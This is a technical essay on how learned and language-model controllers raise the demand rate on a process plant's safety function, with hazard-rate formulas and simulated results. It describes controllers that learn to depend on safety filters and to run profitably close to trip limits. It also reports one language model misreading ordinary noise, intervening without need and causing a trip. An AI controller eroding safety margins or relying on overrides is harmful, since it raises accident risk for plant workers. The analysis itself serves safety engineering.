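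Rice's formula can also give a different demand rate at the same k. If the controller removes slow swings in pressure but leaves the fast ones, the remaining signal crosses its mean more often. For example, if the standard deviation of the pressure halves while that of its rate of change stays the same, ν₀ doubles, and so does the rate of demands from fluctuation.

Steadier control also makes the demand rate more sensitive to small errors. With a standard deviation of 1 bar, a measurement error that removes half a bar of margin would multiply the demands from fluctuation by about 11. With a standard deviation of 0.5 bar, the same error would multiply them by 100. If the controller held the vessel even closer to 30 bar, at 29 bar, it would have to reduce the standard deviation to about 0.24 bar to keep demands from fluctuation to no more than ten a year. At 29 bar with a standard deviation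 of 1 bar, the pressure would pass 30 bar between three and four times an hour.

### Slow drift and clustered crossings

In a real plant, the mean can drift over days as the weather or feed composition changes, rather than staying constant as assumed so far. *The response of grandstands driven by filtered Gaussian white noise processes* (2015), which deals with structural vibration, gives the crossing rate for a signal whose mean changes with time. When the drift is slow compared with the fluctuations, this rate reduces to Rice's formula evaluated with the margin at each moment. Integrating the rate over time gives the expected number of crossings.

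Drift raises the total demand rate even if the long-run mean pressure stays the same. Suppose the vessel's mean pressure is 0.5 bar above 24.87 bar for half the year and 0.5 bar below it for the rest. Fluctuation then causes demands at a rate of about 1.15 a year at the higher pressure and 0.007 a year at the lower one. The average is 0.58 a year, nearly six times the rate for a constant mean. A monthly report of average pressure could fail to show any of this increase.

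More than 99% of these demands come while the pressure is high, so they cluster. Rice's formula gives only the average rate, so it does not show this clustering. *Exact Variance and Fano Factor for Arbitrary Level Crossings* (Rawat, Morone and colleagues, 2026) derives the variance of the number of crossings for smooth Gaussian signals whose statistics do not change over time. The Fano factor is this variance divided by the mean. It is 1 for events that occur independently at a constant rate, higher if the events cluster, and lower if they are more evenly spaced.

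Rawat and colleagues applied their result to a damped oscillator, such as a weight on a spring with friction, pushed at random. The strength of the damping did not affect the average crossing rate, but it did affect the spacing between crossings. With weak damping, one crossing made another less likely immediately afterwards, while with strong damping, a single slow excursion could produce several crossings close together. As the level moves further from the mean, crossings become rare and the Fano factor approaches 1. At k above 4, ordinary fluctuation should therefore cause little clustering by itself, and drift and upsets are more likely causes. Clustering breaks the assumption, used in many reliability calculations, that demands are independent.

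When the pressure first reaches 30 bar, the safety function closes the feed, so the later crossings in the same excursion never happen. The formula counts those crossings and therefore overestimates the number of demands. Lindgren uses the same reasoning to show that, if a signal starts below a level, the probability that it exceeds the level in a given period is at most the expected number of upward crossings. But if operators restart the vessel while the cause is still present, the pressure may soon reach 30 bar again, and the plant should count that as a new demand.

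### Less time to respond to the alarm

An alarm below the trip setpoint gives operators a chance to prevent a demand. *React or Predict?* (2026), a paper on wireless sensors, defines lead time as the time from the alarm until the signal crosses the threshold.

 It matters because operators need time to notice the alarm, find the cause and act.

Suppose the vessel's alarm is set at 28 bar and a stuck outlet valve makes the pressure climb by 0.1 bar a minute. The lead time is 20 minutes, whatever the normal pressure was. Raising the normal pressure from 24.87 to 25.86 bar shortens the whole climb from about 51 minutes to 41, but all of the lost time comes before the alarm.

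However, the higher pressure sets off the alarm more often. By Rice's formula, fluctuation alone takes the pressure past 28 bar about 390 times a year at the old normal pressure, or roughly once a day. At the new one, this happens about 5,300 times a year, or 15 times a day, and almost none of these alarms require any action. Chemical Engineering's *Understand and Cure High Alarm Rates* gives about 150 alarms a day as the load an operator can generally handle without neglecting other duties, and this alarm alone would account for a tenth of it.

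To get back to one alarm a day, the plant would have to raise the alarm threshold to 29 bar, which would cut the lead time for the stuck valve from 20 minutes to 10. The plant has to choose between more false alarms and less time to respond to real ones.

An alarm that predicts the crossing could recover some of the lost time. Lindgren (1985), in *Optimal Prediction of Level Crossings in Gaussian Processes and Sequences*, worked out when such an alarm should sound, based on a forecast of the signal and of its speed at the crossing. Rodney Martin of NASA's Ames Research Center later studied practical approximations, aiming to minimize false alarms. For the vessel, prediction would help most during a steady climb, such as the one after the valve sticks.

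It would help less with ordinary fluctuation, which is much faster. With six mean crossings an hour and a standard deviation of 1 bar, the pressure typically changes by about 0.6 bar a minute. At that speed it covers the last 2 bar in about three minutes, and the last 1 bar in half that time. Operators can do little in that time, so most of these demands will reach the safety function.

The loss of response time matters most where the designer has counted on the operators. In a layer of protection analysis, the designer may assume, for example, that operators stop nine out of ten upsets before the trip. If they no longer have time, the demand rate from those upsets rises tenfold, even if the upsets are no more frequent. The vessel's design does not rely on operators this way, so its 0.1 demands a year from control loop failures would stay the same.

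## Why a learned controller settles near the setpoint, and what has been measured

Operators choose the vessel's normal pressure, and when they choose a higher one, it is usually to increase profit. Higher pressure might push more gas through the outlet or speed up a downstream reaction. If so, profit rises with pressure up to 30 bar, where the safety function stops production.

Plants ran close to their limits long before learned controllers existed. Many have an optimizing layer above the basic control loops, such as model predictive control, in which a computer repeatedly simulates the near future and picks the most profitable moves that stay within the limits. *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (Alhazmi, 2026) gives figures for the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant used as a research benchmark. The simulation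 shuts the plant down when the reactor pressure reaches 3,000 kPa. In 15 simulated upsets, the pressure peaked at an average of 2,797 kPa under a conventional controller tuned for the plant's economics, about 7% below the limit.

An engineer usually enters a conventional controller's target or limit by hand, whereas a learned controller's margin can result from training without anyone having to write it down.

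### The most profitable margin

Suppose that reducing the vessel's margin earns g a year per bar, and that each trip costs C in lost production and restarting. Profit is highest at the margin where a small further reduction would add as much in trip costs as it earns.

By Rice's formula, the demand rate D from fluctuation grows by a fraction k/σ for each small step of one bar towards the setpoint, where σ is the standard deviation of the pressure and k is the margin divided by σ. The extra trips therefore cost C × D × k/σ per bar. Setting this equal to g gives

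D = gσ / (Ck)

If one standard deviation of margin is worth 500,000 a year and a trip costs 50,000, then D = 10/k. Because k also depends on D, the equation must be solved numerically. With the vessel's figures, k is 4.49, the normal pressure is 25.51 bar and fluctuation causes about 2.2 demands a year. The table gives the results for other trip costs.

| Cost of a trip | Most profitable normal pressure (bar) | Demands a year from fluctuation |
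|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 25.86 | 10 |
| 50,000 | 25.51 | 2.2 |
| 107,000 | 25.34 | 1 |
| 970,000 | 24.87 | 0.1 |

The most profitable demand rate falls to one a year only when a trip costs about 107,000. If a trip costs 50,000, moving from 24.87 to 25.51 bar earns about 320,000 a year and adds about 106,000 in trip costs, so the plant gains even though the move puts its safety function in high-demand mode.

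The calculation includes no SIL target or tolerable hazard rate. It could include the cost of an accident by adding PFDavg times that cost to C. For an accident costing 10 million, this adds 45,000 to the cost of each demand and lowers the optimum to about 1.1 demands a year. By the low-demand formula, the hazard rate would still be about five times the tolerable value. A controller trained in simulation may not encounter even this added cost, because simulated trips tend to work every time. In the Tennessee Eastman simulation, for example, the shutdown acts on the plant's true state rather than on a sensor reading that could be wrong.

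If each trip costs 50,000, and upsets and control loop failures are counted as well as fluctuation, the most profitable margin is 4.49 bar, which gives about 2.4 demands a year. If a learned controller halves the standard deviation of the fluctuation but not the overshoots after upsets, the most profitable margin shrinks to 2.34 bar. The plant then earns about 1.1 million a year more, but the demand rate hardly changes, at 2.2 a year. If the controller halves the overshoots too, the demand rate falls to about 1.3 a year. Better control can therefore reduce demands even when profit sets the margin, but not by much unless it also handles upsets better.

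### Penalties in the reward

The simplest way to include a limit in reinforcement learning is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the process crosses the limit. The penalty for each trip corresponds to C. If the engineer sets it to the true cost of 50,000, successful training leads to about 2.2 demands a year from fluctuation. Reducing that to 0.1 a year would require a penalty about 19 times the true cost.

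Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, measured the effect of the penalty on a simulated 320 MW nuclear plant cooled by molten salt. Their controllers had to follow changes in electricity demand while keeping two temperatures within limits. These limits reduce stress on the equipment and are not trip setpoints. The table shows the share of time spent beyond a limit, averaged over 30 test runs.

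| Penalty weight | Time beyond a limit |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 37% |
| 0.2 | 9.2% |
| 0.3 | 0.39% |
| 0.4 | 0.33% |
| 0.5 | 0.49% |
| Adjusted during training | 0.15% |

Raising the penalty weight from 0.2 to 0.3 cut the time beyond the limits by a factor of about 24. Raising it further brought no clear improvement. The best result came from a method that started the penalty at zero and raised it as long as the controller kept breaking a limit.

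Even with this method, the result depended on the type of neural network. With a network that had a memory of earlier steps, the process spent 8% of the time beyond a limit, about 50 times as much as with one that used only the current state. An engineer could hardly have predicted the margin from the reward alone.

The best controller also stayed very close to the limits. In one test it followed the requested power until a temperature was about to cross its limit, then deviated from the request to keep the temperature just inside. Sun and colleagues had trained it on a simplified model because a single run of the full simulator took days. When they moved it to the full simulator, its actions began to oscillate as the temperature approached the limit, even though they had restricted how fast the actions could change. The oscillation disturbed other variables. They suspect that the simplified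 model, which they built from smooth changes in power, did not capture the plant's response to abrupt ones. On the vessel, such an oscillation would raise the standard deviation just when the margin was smallest.

A very large penalty can still teach a controller to avoid shutdowns that happen often. In *Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning for Secure and Stable Power System Operation* (2026), ten controllers for a power grid received a large penalty whenever a run ended in a failed state. Their total rewards were between −5,000 and −7,000 early in training, but all ten then learned to avoid failed states.

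Rare trips are harder to learn from. Each of those controllers trained for 500,000 steps, which would be 347 days of operation on the vessel at one step a minute. A trip that occurs once a year would happen about once during training, so the controller could hardly learn the difference between one demand a year and one in ten years.

Delay weakens the penalty further because reinforcement learning usually discounts later rewards. The power-grid study used a discount factor of 0.99 per step. At one step a minute, if an action caused a trip eight hours later, the trip would count for less than 1% of its full penalty. Sun and colleagues needed a discount factor of at least about 0.9974 for their bound on violations to hold over runs of 2,250 steps.

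### Limits that hold on average or with a set probability

An engineer can also train the controller to maximize profit subject to a constraint, instead of choosing a penalty. In the standard form for reinforcement learning, the constraint only has to hold on average. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) says this is typically not enough for engineering systems.

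The problem is clearest when the average applies to the process variable itself. If the peak pressure averages 30 bar, it exceeds 30 bar in about half of all runs. Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, found rates of this order in two simulated batch processes. One grows bacteria that produce a blue pigment, with limits on nitrate and on the ratio of pigment to biomass. The other is a chemical reactor that must stay below 420 K for safety and below its maximum volume. They tested a learned controller with and without a margin created by tightening the limits, and compared it with model predictive control.

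| Process and controller | Batches that broke a limit | Product, in each process's own units |
|---|---|---|
| Pigment, learned, no added margin | 82% | 0.169 |
| Pigment, learned, added margin | 1% | 0.166 |
| Pigment, model predictive control | 53% | 0.168 |
| Reactor, learned, no added margin | 44% | 680 |
| Reactor, learned, added margin | 9% | 532 |
| Reactor, model predictive control | 66% | 714 |

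The margin reduced output by about 2% in the pigment process and 22% in the reactor, so a controller rewarded only for product would gain far more from a thin margin in the reactor. The comparison is somewhat unfair to model predictive control, which used a single best estimate of the process and had no margin. It does show that a conventional optimizer also breaks limits often without a margin.

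A chance constraint instead limits the probability of a violation. *PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024), a set of benchmark problems for process control, describes a version that sets a maximum probability of violating each limit at each time step. The vessel runs all year, which at one step a minute is 525,600 steps, so a 1% allowance permits 5,256 minutes beyond the limit, or about 88 hours. Limiting violations to one minute a year would require an allowance of about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per step, about 5,000 times smaller.

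The number of minutes also doesn't determine the number of demands, because those 5,256 minutes could be one long excursion or thousands of short ones. If the vessel's pressure fluctuates as before and spends 1% of the time above 30 bar, it crosses 30 bar about 3,500 times a year. In reality the safety function would close the feed each time, and the plant would hardly run.

When the allowance applies to a whole batch, the number of violations it permits per year depends on how long the batch lasts. A pigment batch takes 240 hours, so a plant running batches back to back would complete about 36 a year. With violations in 1% of them, it would break a limit about once in three years. A reactor batch takes four hours, so the same schedule gives 2,190 batches a year, and at 9% nearly 200 of them would break a limit. If these limits were trip setpoints, the pigment plant's safety function would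 be in low-demand mode and the reactor's would be far into high-demand mode.

A constraint on an average can work if the average is the demand rate. For example, an engineer could require that the controller cause no more than 0.1 trips a year on average. This is difficult to check because trips are so rare. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1 a year, the engineer would need about 30 simulated years without a trip. A fast simulator can provide them, but the result is reliable only if the simulator models upsets accurately.

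### Hard constraints and safety filters

A hard constraint allows no violations. Bo, Agyeman and colleagues (2023) designed one for a simulated reactor in *Control invariant set enhanced safe reinforcement learning*. It uses a control invariant set, a set of process states from which some action can always keep the process inside the set.

Before each action, a supervisor program uses a process model to predict the next state. If that state lies inside the set, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the program retrains the controller. If a fixed number of attempts produces no safe action, the program uses one from a prepared table. To allow for disturbances, it looks for the worst one within assumed bounds and checks that the process would stay inside the set.

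Bo and colleagues prove that the process then never leaves the set, provided that a safe action is always found in time, the model is correct, and disturbances stay within their bounds. On the vessel, such a program might keep the pressure below 29.5 bar through any ordinary surge in the feed. An outlet valve that sticks half closed would probably exceed those bounds, and the pressure could still reach 30 bar.

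A hard constraint also does not remove the incentive. Bo and colleagues prefer the largest possible set because it gives the controller the most room. If profit rises with pressure, the best operating point may then be at the edge of that set, where the only margin left is the distance to the trip setpoint.

A safety filter is a program that checks each action the controller proposes and replaces unsafe ones. Despite its name, it is part of the control system, not the safety function. Researchers disagree about how a filter affects what the controller learns. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that a controller trained behind a filter may come to depend on it and perform badly without it. If the filter corrects every dangerous action without lowering the reward, nothing in training discourages the controller from proposing such actions.

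*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), a robotics paper, describes the opposite case. Its robot trains and works with the same filter. Because overrides interfere with its task during training, the robot learns to avoid unnecessary ones. The difference between the two cases may be whether an override reduces the controller's reward.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) claims to prove that a controller can learn without regard to the filter and, after enough training, still perform as well as one trained to account for the safety constraints. This result concerns performance with the filter in place, so a controller could perform perfectly and still need the filter every day.

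Reliance on the filter affects the demand rate because filters can fail. Suppose a filter on the vessel has to override the controller 1,000 times a year, each override prevents a rise to 30 bar, and the filter fails to act once in 100 times. The safety function then receives ten demands a year. If the controller needed only ten overrides a year, the safety function would receive one demand in ten years with the same filter.

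### Trips and overrides on simulated plants

Alhazmi's main experiment is evidence that a learned controller can prevent trips. He placed a large reasoning model, a language model that works through intermediate steps before it answers, above the basic control of the Tennessee Eastman plant. The model could change setpoints within limits, switch on protective control routines prepared by engineers, or order a shutdown. A separate program checked each proposal, sometimes by simulating its effect.

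The models were not trained for this task or rewarded for production, so they are not the kind of learned controller that might push the vessel towards 30 bar. Each of the 13 scenarios ran three times with different measurement noise, and each run simulated 48 hours of operation.

| Controller | Trips in 39 runs | Proposals rejected by the fixed checks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic control | 15 | – |
| Conventional advanced control | 0 | – |
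| Claude Sonnet-5, high reasoning effort | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low reasoning effort | 1 | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 13 |

Sonnet-5 at high effort also kept a slightly wider margin than the conventional advanced control. In the 15 runs in which basic control tripped, its peak pressure averaged 2,774 kPa, compared with 2,797 kPa for the conventional control, but it ran with about 19% less reactant feed. Alhazmi attributes this to instructions that put safety ahead of throughput, so here, too, the margin depended on what the designer asked for. He suggests adding an instruction to restore production once the plant is safe.

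The results do not give a yearly demand rate. Alhazmi chose the 15 safety-critical runs because basic control tripped in all of them. Even if the runs count as independent, zero trips in 15 runs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a trip probability of up to 18% per upset. With 12 such upsets a year, this could mean up to 2.2 demands a year. The language model may not have been essential, because a simple table of rules with access to the same protective routines also kept the plant running.

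One of the trips was a demand without a failure. The feed composition was fluctuating at random, which basic control could handle by itself. GLM-5.2 mistook this for a combination of faults, cut production and moved several setpoints. After 16.5 hours, one of the vessels had drained to its low-level trip. Together, the four model configurations intervened in 42 of the 60 runs that needed no intervention, but only this run led to a trip.

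The checks rejected only 3 proposals from Sonnet-5 at high effort, compared with about 99 accepted actions. For GLM-5.2, they rejected 27, compared with about 142 accepted actions. Alhazmi repeated the Sonnet-5 runs without the checks, and again there were no trips. Sonnet-5 did not need the checks to avoid trips in these runs, but it had also never been trained with such checks in place.

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, used the Tennessee Eastman process and a simulated paper machine to test controllers that did learn their task. They scored each controller on how often it broke limits, how bad its worst cases were and how quickly it recovered. They then calculated the share of controllers that they would have put into service but that proved unsafe.

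| Type of controller | Unsafe share of those put into service |
|---|---|
| Learned, no safety constraint | 29.4% |
| Conventional feedback control | 22.3% |
| Model predictive control | 18.7% |
| Model predictive control designed for uncertainty | 11.2% |
| Learned, with safety methods | 10.6% to 14.2% |

Learning did worse than ordinary feedback control without a safety constraint, but with one it did better than standard model predictive control and about as well as the version designed for uncertainty. These results are not trip rates, because the score combines several measures and the paper machine's limits concern product quality.

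Jang and colleagues also developed a test that a learned controller must pass before it goes into service. The test reduced the unsafe share to 4.4%, and the plant fell back on conventional control in 11.4% of runs. When operating conditions differed by 30% from those assumed in the test, the unsafe share rose to 19.4%. A new source of feed, for example, could cause such a difference at a real plant.

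Learned controllers can also add fluctuation of their own. In *Suppressing High-Frequency Action Noise in DRL-Based Process Control*, Si, Pan and colleagues (2026) filtered the signals and restricted the actions of a learned controller on a methanol regeneration column. This reduced fluctuations in steam use, cooling water, sulfur concentration and methanol make-up by 83% to 91% compared with a standard learned controller, not with conventional control. The standard controller fluctuated about six to eleven times as much, so the result is also a reason for caution about learned controllers that lack these measures.

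### Claims about operating plants

Imubit, which sells plant optimizers based on reinforcement learning, claims that its software makes trips less likely. The software moves setpoints towards more profitable operation and, according to the company, keeps process variables from drifting towards their trip points. It also rejects any move that risks breaking a limit. Imubit gives no trip counts and names no plants to support its claim.

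The claim is plausible for a plant where most trips come from slow drift or late operator reactions, if the software's own limits lie well inside the trip setpoints. It is less plausible where profit rises up to the limit, so the software may use most of the margin. Imubit also says that its optimization does not challenge the SIL of any safety function, because the safety function can still override the software. This is true of the hardware and the logic, but the demand rate can still rise.

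All the experiments described here took place in simulation, so none measured how often a learned controller triggers a safety function at an operating plant. Alhazmi notes that no published study has measured the gap between simulation and reality for language models in this role. This evidence therefore doesn't show whether learned controllers raise or lower the demand rate in practice. To find out, a plant would have to compare its yearly trips before and after installing a learned controller, and record the normal operating pressure in both periods. Otherwise a fall in trips might only mean the plant had been running further from its limits.

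## How the accident rate grows with the demand rate

As a learned controller causes more demands on the vessel, demands occur more often while the safety function is in a failed state, which in the example counts as an accident. The low-demand formula, demand rate times PFDavg, overstates the accident rate when demands are frequent. At ten demands a year, it gives 4.5 × 10⁻² accidents a year, or one in 22 years. That is more often than the safety function fails dangerously, which is once in 28 years, so some of those accidents cannot happen. A formula that works at any demand rate has to start from the rate of dangerous failures.

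### From a hidden failure to an accident

Suppose the shutdown valve seizes when a time u remains until the next proof test. If demands arrive at random at an average rate δ, the probability that none arrives in that time is e^(−δu), so the probability of at least one is 1 − e^(−δu). The valve is equally likely to seize at any point in the test interval, so u can be anything from zero to τ. Averaging over all these values gives the share of failures that meet a demand before a test finds them, and multiplying by the failure rate λ gives

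hazard rate ≈ λ × [1 − (1 − e^(−δτ)) / (δτ)]

The derivation assumes that the function fails at most once per test interval, that the first demand after the failure causes the accident, and that technicians repair the function before the process restarts. It also assumes, as before, that every test is perfect.

The two standard measures appear in the formula's limits for small and large δτ. If δτ is small, e^(−δτ) is close to 1 − δτ + (δτ)²/2, and the bracket reduces to δτ/2. The hazard rate is then δ × λτ/2, which is the demand rate times PFDavg. If δτ is large, the fraction in the bracket approaches zero and the hazard rate approaches λ, which is the PFH of a single channel.

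Industry uses a similar formula, the Henley-Kumamoto equation: λ × (1 − e^(−δτ/2)). *Why 'Hazardous Event Rate' Matters*, an engineering blog post by the chip maker Analog Devices, quotes it from an IEC technical report. The equation treats every failure as staying hidden for exactly half an interval unless a demand comes first, which makes the result too high by at most about 15%.

### The vessel from 0.1 to 100 demands a year

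The vessel's safety function has a failure rate of 0.036 a year and a test every quarter.

| Demands a year | Failures that meet a demand before a test | Hazard rate, per year | One accident in | Demand rate × PFDavg, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,200 years | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1 | 12% | 4.1 × 10⁻³ | 240 years | 4.5 × 10⁻³ |
| 10 | 63% | 2.3 × 10⁻² | 44 years | 4.5 × 10⁻² |
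| 100 | 96% | 3.4 × 10⁻² | 29 years | 4.5 × 10⁻¹ |
| Upper limit | 100% | 3.6 × 10⁻² | 28 years | – |

At one demand a year, the simple product is about 9% too high. At ten, it is twice the true value and above the ceiling. With a demand every hour, it would give 39 accidents a year for a function that fails once in 28 years. Analog Devices does a similar calculation for a SIL 1 function with hourly demands, gets about one accident per shift, and concludes that PFD is no use in high-demand mode.

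Using λ instead is safe for a single channel but can be very pessimistic. Just above one demand a year, where the standard switches to PFH, λ is nearly nine times the vessel's actual hazard rate. At ten demands a year, it is 1.6 times the actual rate.

The 1998 proof-test criterion, eight demands a year for the vessel, falls in the middle of this transition. At that rate, by the full formula, 57% of failures are followed by a demand before the next proof test.

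In all these figures, every demand counts as dangerous. Suppose instead that the vessel could withstand 31 bar without damage. If its ten demands a year came from ordinary fluctuation, only about 1% would pass 31 bar, so the dangerous demand rate would be 0.1 a year and the hazard rate would be back at 4.5 × 10⁻⁴. If the ten demands came from upsets, 37% would pass 31 bar and the hazard rate would be about 1.2 × 10⁻², about 28 times higher. The cause of the demands can therefore affect the hazard rate more than the choice of formula does.

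### The limit breaks before the mode changes

The vessel's hazard rate passes the tolerable 10⁻³ a year at about 0.23 demands a year by the full formula, or 0.22 by the simple product. That is one demand every four to five years, well within low-demand mode. PFDavg is still 4.5 × 10⁻³ and the function still qualifies for SIL 2, so neither the mode nor the SIL shows that the plant has exceeded its limit. By the time the demand rate reaches one a year and the mode changes, the hazard rate is four times the tolerable value.

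This order of events follows from the design, which had a margin of only about a factor of two at 0.1 demands a year. It would have needed a margin of about a factor of ten for the limit to hold up to the boundary.

The vessel's hazard rate may already exceed the limit before a learned controller changes anything. If fluctuation and upsets are counted as well as control loop failures, the vessel receives about 0.27 demands a year at a normal pressure of 24.87 bar. Its hazard rate is then 1.2 × 10⁻³, slightly above the limit. When a trip costs 50,000, the most profitable margin gives 2.4 demands a year and a hazard rate of 8.9 × 10⁻³, nine times the limit.

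exida's *The Unverifiable Demand Rate* makes the general case. It argues that the process industry has no means of validating the assumed rate before a plant operates, and that a wrong assumption can push the hazard rate to nearly ten times the tolerable value even though the safety function meets its target. The vessel's figures show how such a factor can arise: going from 0.1 to one demand a year multiplies its hazard rate by 9.3. exida recommends that designers never assume fewer than one demand in ten years. The vessel's designer followed that rule exactly, and it would not have been enough.

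### Each further demand adds less

When the demand rate is near 0.1 a year, one more demand a year adds about 4.4 × 10⁻³ to the vessel's hazard rate. At ten a year it adds 1.0 × 10⁻³, and at 100 only 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. At 100 a year, a demand follows almost every failure before the next test, so extra demands only make the accident happen a few days earlier.

The hazard rate keeps rising after the demand rate crosses into high-demand mode. It increases by 3.7 × 10⁻³ between 0.1 and one demand a year, and by 1.9 × 10⁻² between one and ten. The curve flattens only when there are several demands in each test interval.

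The same flattening means that reducing demands helps less when they are frequent. Halving them from 100 to 50 a year lowers the vessel's hazard rate by 4%, while halving them from one to 0.5 lowers it by 48%. A plant with a very active learned controller could therefore remove most of its trips without becoming much safer.

The ceiling is 36 times the tolerable rate. A single channel would stay within the limit at every demand rate only if its failure rate were below 10⁻³ a year, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. The 2025 white paper from NTNU and SINTEF, a Norwegian university and research institute, shows the same relationship in a graph. As demands become more frequent, the PFD needed to meet a fixed hazard rate falls, while the PFH needed stays the same.

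### PFDavg improves as the risk gets worse

Engineers usually calculate PFDavg as if only tests reveal failures. Hokstad (2014), in *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems*, derives a formula in which demands reveal them too, so PFDavg depends on the demand rate. The formula holds only if the plant treats each demand as a test, which it cannot always do.

For the vessel, dividing the hazard rate by the demand rate gives this version of PFDavg, which falls from 4.5 × 10⁻³ at 0.1 demands a year to 2.3 × 10⁻³ at ten and 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ at 100. The last value is in the SIL 3 band, one level better than the original design, although accidents are 77 times as frequent. The function spends less time in a failed state, so it responds to a larger share of its demands, but there are a thousand times as many demands.

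Hokstad argues for using either this general PFDavg or the hazard rate in both low-demand and high-demand mode, and considers PFH most relevant to continuous mode. *Reliability assessment of safety instrumented systems operating in high demand mode*, a master's thesis from NTNU, also finds that how much a safety function reduces risk depends on the demand rate. Of Hokstad's two measures, the hazard rate seems better for a plant whose demand rate may change. PFDavg means little unless the demand rate is given with it, and an engineer who saw only the improvement from SIL 2 to SIL 3 would draw the wrong conclusion.

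### Repeated failures and repair time

If the function returns to service straight after a demand reveals its failure, it can fail again before the next test. Dropping the assumption of one failure per interval gives a slightly longer formula:

hazard rate = δλ/(λ + δ) × [1 − (1 − e^(−(λ+δ)τ)) / ((λ + δ)τ)]

For the vessel, the two formulas differ by only about 0.3%, because a second failure within three months is very unlikely.

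Tveit (2015), in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, simulated a single channel for which the difference is larger. She measured time in units of the mean time to failure, so λ is 1, and set the test interval to 0.1 and the mean repair time to 0.005. At the vessel's failure rate, the channel would be tested every 2.8 years and repairs would take 51 days on average. The table compares her simulated hazard rates with both formulas.

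| Demands per mean time to failure | One failure per interval | Repeated failures | Simulated, process stopped for repair | Simulated, process running during repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.047 | 0.047 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 0.368 | 0.358 | 0.356 | 0.391 |
| 100 | 0.900 | 0.892 | 0.890 | 1.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.990 | 0.989 | 0.985 | 6.00 |

If the process stops for repairs, even the simpler formula is within about 4% of the simulation. It is slightly too high, partly because the function cannot fail again while it is out of service.

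If the process keeps running after an accident, the accident rate can exceed λ, because several demands can occur before a single failure is repaired. Tveit considers this unrealistic for a single channel, since the plant would have to restart with its safety function still broken. Luiz Oliveira, whose earlier model she followed, told her supervisor that this is unusual but possible if the accident causes only a temporary disruption.

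More likely, a test finds the failure and the operators keep the process running during the repair. At ten demands a year, tests find 37% of the vessel's failures before a demand does. If each repair takes 24 hours, a demand arrives during about 2.7% of them. This adds 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ accidents a year, much less than 2.3 × 10⁻² but more than a third of the tolerable rate.

### What Markov models add

A Markov model describes a system as a set of states, such as working, failed and under repair, with a constant rate for each move from one state to another. Jin, Lundteigen and Rausand (2011), in *Reliability performance of safety instrumented systems*, used a Markov model to cover all demand rates in a single calculation. Their model includes failures, spurious trips and successful responses to demands. For a pressure transmitter, they compared it with a formula based on accident scenarios and found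 it accurate enough in both low-demand and high-demand modes.

The formula adds up three ways an accident can happen. A demand may arrive after a hidden failure but before the next test, or while technicians are repairing a failure that the diagnostics found. The function may also fail while responding to a demand.

Tveit found mistakes in all three terms. In the first, the description does not match the integral. Taken literally, the description counts only the first demand in each test interval, even if that demand comes before the failure, so the calculated hazard rate falls as demands become frequent. The integral counts any demand after the failure and, when λτ is small, gives the same result as the single-channel formula derived above. The other two terms each lack a factor, so their values depend on the unit of time, which is impossible for a probability. With these corrections, the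 scenario formula gave results close to those of her simulation.

She also criticised how the Markov model handles proof tests. These tests happen on fixed dates, but a Markov model needs a constant rate, so Jin and colleagues let hidden failures end at random after an average of half a test interval plus the repair time. Tveit's simulation showed that this underestimates the hazard rate. For the vessel, with instant repairs and ten demands a year, the same substitution gives a hazard rate of 2.0 × 10⁻² a year instead of 2.3 × 10⁻², an error of about 12%. At 0.1 demands a year, the error is under 1%.

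An error of this size hardly matters when the failure rates are uncertain, and it is avoidable. Zimmermann and Hildebrandt (2024), in *An Exact Formula for the Hazardous Event Frequency*, keep the fixed test interval and derive exact formulas for PFDavg and the hazard rate at low, medium and high demand rates.

### Demands that last

So far we have treated a demand as a single moment. But the shutdown valve may have to stay closed for hours, and a leak during that time could also cause an accident. Alizadeh and Sriramula point out in *Impact of Common Cause Failure on Reliability Performance* that the standards' division into modes does not account for this duration. Their example is the blowout preventer, which rarely has to close a well completely but may then have to hold the well's full pressure for weeks.

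When demands are rare, a demand causes an accident if the function failed earlier in the test interval, which has a probability of λτ/2, or if it fails during the demand, which has a probability of λ times the demand's duration. The hazard rate is therefore proportional to half the test interval plus the demand's duration. For the vessel, half the test interval is 1,095 hours, so demands that last a week would raise the hazard rate by about 15%. The demands in Tveit's version of the pressure transmitter last 12 minutes on average, which makes almost no difference.

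Even in low-demand mode, multiplying the demand rate by the PFD can underestimate the hazard rate if demands last very long. *Reliability Modelling of Redundant Safety Systems without Automatic Diagnostics*, by Alizadeh and Sriramula, uses a Markov model of a pressure relief valve that is tested yearly and faces one demand in about 3,000 years. The model gives a PFD of 9.55 × 10⁻³ and a hazard rate of 1.19 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. Multiplying the demand rate by that PFD gives only 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, less than a third of the hazard rate. The rest comes from failures during demands, which the model assumes last 10,000 hours on average, or nearly 14 months. The paper does not justify this duration, although most of the calculated hazard rate depends on it.

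For a single channel that the plant repairs before restarting, longer demands cannot raise the hazard rate above λ, because each accident still requires a failure. They only make the hazard rate approach λ sooner.

### Two channels and a peak in the middle

With two identical channels, either of which can act alone, the hazard rate can rise to a peak and then fall as the demand rate grows, rather than only rising towards a ceiling. Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues found this in *Safety Instrumented Systems operated in the Intermediate Demand Mode*, a conference paper from the same project as Tveit's thesis.

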